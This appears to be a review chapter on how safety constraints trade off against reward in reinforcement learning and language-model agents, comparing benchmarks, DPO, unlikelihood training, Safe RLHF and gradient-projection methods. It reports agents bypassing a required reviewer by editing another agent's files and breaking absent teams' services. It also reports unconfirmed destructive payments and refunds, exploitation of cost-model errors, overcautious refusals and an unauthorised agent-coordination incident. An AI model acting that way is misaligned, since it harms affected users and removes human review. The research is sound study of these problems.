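In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved this kind of benchmark onto graphics processors, which made much longer tests practical. They ran seven constrained algorithms on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs each and 500 million steps per run. The budget was again 25.

No method was best at both staying within the budget and earning reward. PPO-Lag stayed within the budget on 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but earned the highest reward of any safe agent on only two. P3O, which increases its penalty when the policy exceeds the budget, came first on eight but was safe on only 71%. FOCOPS, which limits how far each update may move the policy, came first on six and was safe on 83%.

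Other benchmarks rank the same methods differently. In *HASARD* (2025), a set of tasks in a first-person game, a controlled multiplier consistently met the budget and most often beat the other methods, while P3O exceeded the budget in several environments. Ganai and colleagues found that P3O stayed within budget on two Safety Gym tasks but performed only moderately well, though they were comparing it with their own method.

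Final scores also don't show what happened during training. Of four methods compared on the easiest level of CRAX, P3O learned fastest on average. But it also exceeded the budget most on all but one of the tasks where any of the four exceeded it during training. On a humanoid speed task, its average overshoot was larger than the budget itself, even though the final policy was safe. The controlled multiplier overshot less than the ordinary one on every task where either overshot, as the theory of damping predicts.

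Tomilin and colleagues also measured how much results depend on chance. The 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the mean with three training runs and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs agreed closely, but the next 17 gave different results. Many older comparisons used three to five runs, including Turner and colleagues', which used five per set of levels.

PPO-Lag lost much more reward when Tomilin and colleagues lowered its budget from 25 to 15 than it gained when they raised it from 25 to 35. HASARD also found lower reward at tighter budgets. These results again match the shape of the trade-off curve, but the agents could be earning much less reward than the best achievable at each budget.

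### How far the agents are from the best safe policy

These experiments show that penalties and budgets can greatly reduce a trained network's side effects, sometimes with no less reward than a network trained without them. They do not measure how much reward an agent must give up to be safe, because each comparison mixes the reward that the budget rules out with how far each of the two training runs fell short of its own best attainable reward. The unconstrained run can fall far short. In one of Ji and colleagues' tasks, where a wheel-like point robot pushes a box, an agent within budget earned 5.3 times as much reward as unconstrained PPO. A constraint cannot raise the best attainable reward, so PPO had reached less than a fifth of it.

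The shortfall of safe training can be large too. In another task, a four-legged robot pushes a box. The best agent within budget earned 53% of PPO's reward. CPO earned 46% with no cost at all, while PPO exceeded the budget by 31%. Suppose the owner draws one of these last two policies at random before each run, choosing PPO 76% of the time:

- expected cost is $0.76 \times 1.31 + 0.24 \times 0 \approx 1.0$ times the budget;
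- expected reward is $0.76 \times 100\% + 0.24 \times 46\% \approx 87\%$.

So choosing at random between two existing policies, with no further training, would meet the budget and earn far more reward than any of the agents that met it. Few owners would want a policy chosen this way, but it is a valid solution to the problem the algorithms were trying to solve, so the best safe policy must earn at least as much reward.

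CRAX contains evidence that low reward under a safety constraint can come from the training settings or the choice of algorithm rather than from the constraint itself. On a box-pushing task, three constrained algorithms earned between 25 and 34 when a general PPO setting that limits the size of each policy update was 0.3. Lowering it to 0.1 raised their reward to about 81. On a task where a humanoid has to walk under a low ceiling, PPO-Lag earned 2,719 and a constrained version of SAC earned 4,988, both within the safety budget.

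Better training can raise the highest known safe reward, but showing that an agent has reached the optimum also requires an upper bound. The dual function gives this bound only if the policy for the penalized reward is exactly optimal, which deep reinforcement learning cannot certify. Optimality is easier to check in small games. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that in two such games, with a cost limit of 0.5, CPO slowly converged to the optimal policy roughly within the limit, while PPO-Lag did not converge. In four other games, neither algorithm converged within a million steps.

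## Language models and tool-using agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools, which are programs that edit a file, send a message or pay for an order. The agents' side effects are changes to records that other people use. Researchers usually can't compute the best safe policy for a language model, just as they usually can't for deep networks in simulators. One benchmark avoids this problem by building a harmless solution into every task.

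### Penalties and feedback in a shared code base

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, put two agents, Alice and Bob, in the same code repository with separate tasks. Each can edit only its own files. Alice's task needs a change to one of Bob's files, which the rules require her to request from a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops answering. Bob can still edit the file, and the researchers count it as a favour if he makes the change for Alice without review. Neither agent earns points for the other's success.

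The side effects fall on other teams, which have no agent present but whose services read the same files. In a "trap" task, the obvious change breaks one of these services. For example, Alice's service needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but a shared setting limits every service to 100. Bob could raise the limit for everyone, but he could instead add a separate limit for Alice's service. The researchers checked that every trap has a harmless solution like this one. So if only damage to other teams counts as a cost, the best safe policy completes every task and gives up no reward.

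Across four models, Bob did Alice at least one favour in 58.8% of runs. On trap tasks, 43.7% of the favours were harmful, meaning another team's tests failed after the favour and passed again once the researchers undid it.

Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm with one model, GPT-6-Luna, on 200 trap tasks per condition. Agents normally earn 10 points for each test their own work passes. Under the harm penalty, both agents also lost 10 points for each failed test belonging to an absent team. Under raw feedback, they lost no points, but before the next task they received a report listing the failed tests, error messages and files responsible. Causal feedback also named the exact edit that caused each failure. The numbers of favours below are calculated from the published percentages.

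| Condition | Favour rate | Harmful share of favours | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | Alice's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 | 77.5% |
| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 | 70.5% |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 | 83.0% |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but Alice completed 14 fewer tasks. Some of this loss was unnecessary. In one case, Bob made a harmless change when there was no penalty, but with the penalty he only endorsed the same proposal, and Alice kept asking the absent reviewer to approve it. Feedback reduced harm about as much and raised Alice's success, probably because the agents could learn from it which changes were dangerous. The penalty showed them only how many tests had failed, and an agent that cannot distinguish harmful changes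 from harmless ones can protect its score only by making fewer changes.

The agents received the penalty as a rule in their instructions and were not trained on these scores. The experiment therefore shows how one model responds to a stated penalty, not what gradient training on it would produce. It also shows that a model can start far enough from the best safe policy to improve on both measures at once.

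A stricter rule told agents to make only the changes their own task needed. This eliminated favours, but it also stopped Alice from completing her tasks, since each one depended on Bob's file. In a smaller test of 100 tasks, the reviewer was available throughout. The favours disappeared, and Alice's success rate rose from 54% to 93%. The amount of reward lost to the prohibition therefore depended mostly on whether the workplace offered a permitted way to complete the task.

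### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) did change the models' parameters. He used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates its tools. A third scores each run from 0 to 3 on safety and, separately, on helpfulness.

In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without saying how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After the training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

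Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs. Let $y^+$ be the better output, $y^-$ the worse one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of it from before training. DPO minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

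This makes the better output more probable relative to the worse one. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the copy. The pairs came from the runs of 27 language models, and the two runs in each pair differed by at least 2 points. Half of the tasks supplied training pairs, and the other half were for testing. One model scored the training data, and a different model scored the test runs.

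Plaut expected helpfulness training to undo safety training, as it often does in chat models. To measure this, he calculated the share of the safety gain that survived:

$$\frac{\text{safety}(S \text{ then } H) - \text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S) - \text{safety}(H)}$$

If a model scores 2.5 after safety training ($S$) alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training ($H$) alone and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, 84% of the 1-point safety gain remains, which was also the average in the experiments. When helpfulness training came first, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained.

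The models stayed safe but remained much less helpful than those trained on helpfulness alone, so the result is less encouraging than it sounds. Plaut acknowledges that his helpfulness training may have been ineffective.

His trade-off plot shows how much each trained model's safety and helpfulness scores changed from its starting point. The points fall close to a downward-sloping line, which accounts for 77% of the variation. Training on both goals at once produced another point on the same line. An owner could do about as well as this joint training by randomly choosing a safety-trained or helpfulness-trained model for each request.

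Some policies do better than this line, so it is not the trade-off curve. An agent that looks up the missing information before acting typically scores 3 for both safety and helpfulness. Before training, Phi 4, one of the four models Plaut trained, scored 1.74 for safety and 2.69 for helpfulness. GPT-5.1, which he did not train, was much safer and almost as helpful, with scores of 2.51 and 2.60. The two scores were almost uncorrelated across the runs used for training, so the scoring method doesn't explain the line either.

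The line seems to measure the limit of this kind of training on these models. Plaut had far fewer pairs for the joint goal than for either goal alone. The pairs were also fixed in advance and came mostly from other models, so the agents could not try their own strategies and learn from the scores.

### Training on actions an agent must not take

Kovalenko and Redchych tested a more direct approach in their simulated office. They first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate correct runs. On office tasks like those in training, its success rate rose from 53% to 99%, and it stopped deleting and sending things without confirmation.

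The habit of asking for confirmation transferred poorly to an online shop whose tools were not in the model's training. The success rate there rose from 74% to 83%, but payments, cancellations and refunds made without confirmation also rose, from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks.

The researchers then continued training on 7,580 pairs of actions. Each pair starts from the same point in a conversation and has a good next action and a bad one, such as cancelling a meeting before the user has agreed. They compared DPO with two methods that directly lower the probability of the bad action. One of them, unlikelihood training, uses the loss

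$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln\big(1 - p_t\big)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token of the bad action and $n$ is the number of tokens to suppress. The other, negative preference optimisation, limits how hard training pushes once the action has become unlikely. A control model received the same amount of extra training on good examples only.

| Continued training | Success in the shop | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
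|---|---|---|
| Good examples only (control) | 83.7% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood | 62.9% | 16 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 71.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 67.1% | 5 |

DPO prevented 19 unconfirmed calls, but the agent failed about 91 more tasks. The result is worse than it appears, because a task counts as a success only if the agent also obeys the safety rules. Removing violations should therefore have raised the score, so other mistakes must have increased by more than violations fell.

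Unlikelihood training shows how such mistakes arise. Its bad examples included handling items one at a time when a single call could handle them all. In the shop, the agent's success at adding several items to a cart then fell from 96% to 30%, because it had learned to avoid an action that only resembled the bad one.

One variant, trained only on the pairs in which the bad action was a needless refusal to call a tool, did better than the control on both measures, with 87.8% success and 16 unconfirmed calls. But on a separate test in which no tool fits the request, the share of requests it correctly declined fell from 77.5% to 36.2%. Training on good examples caused a similar problem. When Kovalenko and Redchych added examples of declining because no tool fitted, the model regained that skill, but its unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from 24 to 64. Training data that makes a model more cautious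 in one situation can evidently make it less cautious in another, so testing for a single harm can make it look as if safety involves no trade-off.

### The alignment tax

Most work on how safety training affects ability concerns chat models, and its usual measure is the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a difference between scores before and after safety training:

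$$\text{tax} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

$\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. If a model follows 64% of the instructions in a test before safety training and 57% afterwards, the tax on that test is 7 points. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts an improvement as a tax of zero, while the simple difference makes the tax negative. If a researcher averages simple differences across tests, a gain in mathematics can hide a loss in following instructions.

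The comparison policy here is the same model before safety training, not the best policy it could have learned. An unchanged score therefore doesn't show that the model is as capable as any safe model could be. The tests also measure skills such as mathematics and programming, so an agent that asks for confirmation too often could score just as well and still get less work done.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, formulate training as minimising a safety loss while keeping ability within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of its starting value. This formulation follows the task-first priority order, with $\varepsilon$ as the slack, so it sets no limit on harm.

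### Separate models of reward and cost

Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues published in 2024, uses a budget instead. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the predicted score. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm. Safe RLHF separates them:

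1. People judge which of two answers is more helpful and, as a separate question, which is more harmful.
2. A reward model learns to predict the judgements of helpfulness, and a cost model learns to predict the judgements of harm.
3. The language model $\pi$ trains to maximise the average reward score $R$ over prompts $x$ and answers $y$ while keeping the average cost score $C$ within a budget:

$$\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d$$

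Safe RLHF uses the primal-dual method to maximize a language model's reward while keeping its expected cost within a budget. As with any budget on expected cost, harmless answers to many prompts can offset a harmful answer to one. The budget also limits only the harm that the cost model predicts, so the language model can exploit the cost model's mistakes.

Later methods simplify the procedure. MoCAN, also from 2024, estimates the right multiplier first and then trains the language model once against it. BFPO, from 2025, turns judgements of safety and helpfulness into a single ranking and trains on that directly. Niu and colleagues ran all three as baselines for their own method, null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO). These are some of the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct:

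| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | School mathematics, GSM8K | Instructions, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 96.2% |
| Safe RLHF | 41.3% | 44.8% | 51.7% | 52.6% |
| MoCAN | 6.8% | 36.5% | 75.0% | 95.7% |
| BFPO | 4.2% | 29.7% | 78.3% | 97.2% |
| NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4% | 93.2% |

Safe RLHF made the model both less capable and less safe in this test, so a trade-off between capability and safety cannot explain the result. The model's developer had already given it safety training, and settings suited to a model without that training may have damaged it. The researchers used the official code for each baseline, but they were comparing these baselines with their own method, so this result alone is weak evidence against reward and cost models.

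BFPO is the more informative comparison. It reduced harmful answers and improved mathematics and instruction-following scores, so an alignment tax is not inevitable, even for a method that does nothing special to prevent one. The gains may be due to BFPO's training data, which included general material as well as safety examples.

### Removing the part of an update that lowers ability

Gradient projection tries to prevent the tax at each training step. A safety update moves millions of parameters at once, and some of those movements may also damage general skills. Projection keeps the rest of the update and removes the damaging part. In the version by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, a step works like this:

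1. Choose a small set of examples for each ability to protect, such as truthfulness. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on each set, which gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest.
2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, written $u_1, u_2, \dots$
3. Compute the gradient $g$ of the safety loss.
4. Remove the part of $g$ that lies along the protected directions:
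$$\tilde g = g - \sum_j \langle g, u_j\rangle\, u_j$$
5. Move the parameters a small step in the direction $-\tilde g$. Recompute the protected directions every few steps, because they change as the model changes.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how far $g$ points along $u_j$. Suppose a model has two parameters, a safety gradient of $(-3, 4)$ and one protected direction, $(1, 0)$. Their inner product is −3, so an ordinary safety step would raise the ability loss. Projection replaces the gradient with $(0, 4)$. A step against this new gradient lowers the safety loss faster than a step in any other direction that leaves the ability loss unchanged to a first approximation.

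Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with about 10,000 safety examples. The table gives the results for Llama, which was first trained to imitate safe answers and then trained with DPO. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
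| Safety: WildChat | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Short factual questions: SimpleQA | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Following instructions: IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Robustness to altered text: AdvGLUE | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |

Projection recovered more than half of the loss in instruction following, but a loss of 9.6 points remained. It also reduced the safety gain on WildChat by nearly a third. After imitation alone, Qwen's robustness score fell from 77.6 to 69.5 without projection and to 69.7 with it, so projection did almost nothing to prevent the drop.

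The paper summarises each method by its average gain over the starting model. Projection raised this gain from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen. The average combines safety and ability, so a large gain in safety can hide a remaining loss of ability. The paper recommends checking the separate scores as well.

Results depend on which abilities are protected. In an experiment with DPO on Qwen, protecting only truthfulness recovered most of the loss on factual questions, but the model followed instructions slightly less well than without projection. Protecting truthfulness and helpfulness separately worked better. The protection raised the training time for imitation from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general training data took over 4 hours.

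### Protecting what each layer computes

Niu and colleagues' NSPO protects the results of a layer's calculations instead of a loss. Much of a language model consists of weight matrices, each of which multiplies a list of numbers coming from the previous layer. The method has four steps:

1. Run 1,000 examples of general text, mathematics and code through the original model. For each weight matrix $W$, collect its inputs as the columns of a matrix $K$.
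2. Find the directions that these inputs hardly use. They are the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$ whose eigenvalues are close to zero, and they make up the approximate null space.
3. Compute the safety gradient by reinforcement learning and keep only the part that lies in those directions.
4. Apply the resulting change $\Delta$ to the weights. Because $\Delta K \approx 0$,
$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K \approx WK$$

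For example, if the third number in a layer's input is zero for all the general examples, training can freely change the weights that multiply it without changing the layer's output on those examples.

This protection is stronger than a first-order one because if $\Delta K$ is exactly zero, the outputs do not change however large $\Delta$ is. If the same holds for every matrix and nothing else in the network changes, the whole model computes the same results on those examples as before. The guarantee does not extend to other text. Real inputs also rarely leave any direction completely unused, so Niu and colleagues treat eigenvalues below 0.0005 as zero, which makes the protection approximate even on the chosen examples.

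The experiments compared NSPO with a common alternative, a penalty for moving away from the original model. Reinforcement learning without either made the models safe but damaged their abilities. The penalty preserved the abilities but lost much of the safety gain, because it discourages every change, including useful ones. NSPO kept most of the safety gain and most of the abilities.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, NSPO cut harmful answers on SORRY-Bench from 41.9% to 19.5%, and none of the seven ability scores fell by more than 0.04 points. On Llama, the largest drop was 2.92 points, from 96.15% to 93.23% on AlpacaEval, although the paper's text gives the largest degradation as 2.67%. The abstract's claim of safety "without sacrificing accuracy on general tasks" fits the Qwen results better than the Llama ones. None of the 14 benchmarks specifically measures how often a model refuses harmless requests,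 so the models could have become overcautious without these scores showing it.

### Why "no loss to first order" is not "no loss"

The other projection methods rely on a straight-line approximation. If the parameters change by $\Delta\theta$, an ability loss $L$ with gradient $g_r$ changes by

$$L(\theta + \Delta\theta) - L(\theta) = \langle g_r, \Delta\theta\rangle + \text{terms of order } \|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

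Projection makes only the first term zero. Suppose the ability loss in the two-parameter example is $L(x,y) = x + y^2/2$ and training starts at $(0,0)$. The gradient there is $(1,0)$, so projection allows any movement in $y$. A step of size 0.1 along the projected gradient $(0,4)$ takes $y$ to −0.4 and raises the ability loss by 0.08, although the approximation predicted no rise.

Smaller steps help only if the algorithm recomputes the protected direction. If it takes ten steps of size 0.01 but keeps the original direction, $y$ again reaches −0.4 and the loss again rises by 0.08. Recomputing the direction before each step reduces the total rise to about 0.006, but such small rises could add up because training can take thousands of steps.

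Sun, Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence in their experiments. With DPO on Qwen, the score on factual questions was 3.35 when they recomputed the directions every five steps and 1.50 when they never recomputed them, about the same as without projection. They describe their guarantee as local and do not claim that it preserves abilities in general.

SAVeR² uses a one-sided version of projection for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Sun, Liu and colleagues look for the gradient closest to the safety gradient $g_s$ that does not conflict with the reasoning gradient $g_r$:

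$$\min_{\tilde g}\, \|\tilde g - g_s\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \tilde g, g_r\rangle \ge 0$$

If the two gradients already agree, nothing changes. If they conflict, the solution removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g = g_s - \frac{\min\big(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle\big)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

SAVeR² keeps more of the safety update than the two-sided version does. With a safety gradient of $(3, 4)$ and a reasoning gradient of $(1, 0)$, a step that improves safety also improves reasoning, so SAVeR² leaves it unchanged. The two-sided version would reduce it to $(0, 4)$, removing the part that helps both. Sun, Liu and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning on models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. Their claim that projection eliminates the loss of reasoning needs that experimental support, because their argument covers only first-order effects.

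### When projection removes the safety update

If the two gradients conflict strongly, little of the safety update survives. Split $g_r$ into a part parallel to $g_s$ and a part perpendicular to it, and let $\gamma$ be the squared length of the parallel part divided by that of the perpendicular part. When the gradients conflict, the squared length that remains is

$$\|\tilde g\|^2 = \frac{\|g_s\|^2}{1+\gamma}$$

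For the gradients $(-3, 4)$ and $(1, 0)$, $\gamma$ is $0.36/0.64 \approx 0.56$, so 64% of the squared length remains. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, nothing remains because the perpendicular part is zero.

The two-route robot's policy has only one parameter, so any step that protects the vase also lowers the reward. Suppose the robot currently takes each route half the time. If the designer protects task reward by projection, the algorithm removes the whole safety update, and the robot keeps breaking the vase on half its runs, twice as often as the budget allows. With a Lagrange multiplier, training would instead lower the reward until the robot met the budget. Projection can find safety improvements that don't reduce reward, but it doesn't determine how much reward to give up when none are left.

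The experiments show milder versions of this problem. When Niu and colleagues collected inputs from 2,000 general examples instead of 500, the models kept more of their abilities but became less safe. This is because a larger sample leaves fewer unused directions for safety training to change.

To preserve the safety update, SAVeR² protects only the reasoning examples whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient. This reduces $\gamma$ but leaves out the examples that safety training is most likely to damage. If those examples represent a distinct skill, such as reasoning about dangerous chemicals for a legitimate purpose, the method may stop protecting that skill without recording any conflict.

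### Evidence from released models

Choudhury and colleagues report rates of harm and task success for models from four companies in their main experiment. The rates come from the runs in which both warm-up tasks were harmless.

| Model | Alice's tasks completed | Harmful share of favours on trap tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70.0% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.2% | 70.3% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2% | 75.2% |
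| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 0.0% |

The safest model completed the fewest tasks, but the other three do not follow that pattern. Gemini completed fewer tasks than GPT, yet a larger share of its favours did harm. Low task success is also unusual as a measure here, because Alice could hardly ever succeed unless Bob bypassed the review. When Claude played Bob, it often endorsed her proposal and left the file alone, as the rules required.

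This caution did not carry over to a second benchmark, built from real open-source projects, where Claude agents did favours on 89% of tasks, more than any other model. That benchmark had no absent teams, so it could not show whether the favours were harmful.

These comparisons do not measure how much reward a model loses when it is trained for safety, because the models also differ in size, data and other training. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the safety objective and test both on the same agent tasks. Side effects would have to be counted separately from success, because the verifiers that Abrich tested in AppWorld and WorkArena sometimes passed runs with unrequested changes.

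Choudhury and colleagues also cite an incident at OpenAI, in which agents coordinated without authorisation, as an example of unforeseen harm from interacting agents. OpenAI published its account of the incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, in August 2026. A single incident shows that such harm can occur but not how often.
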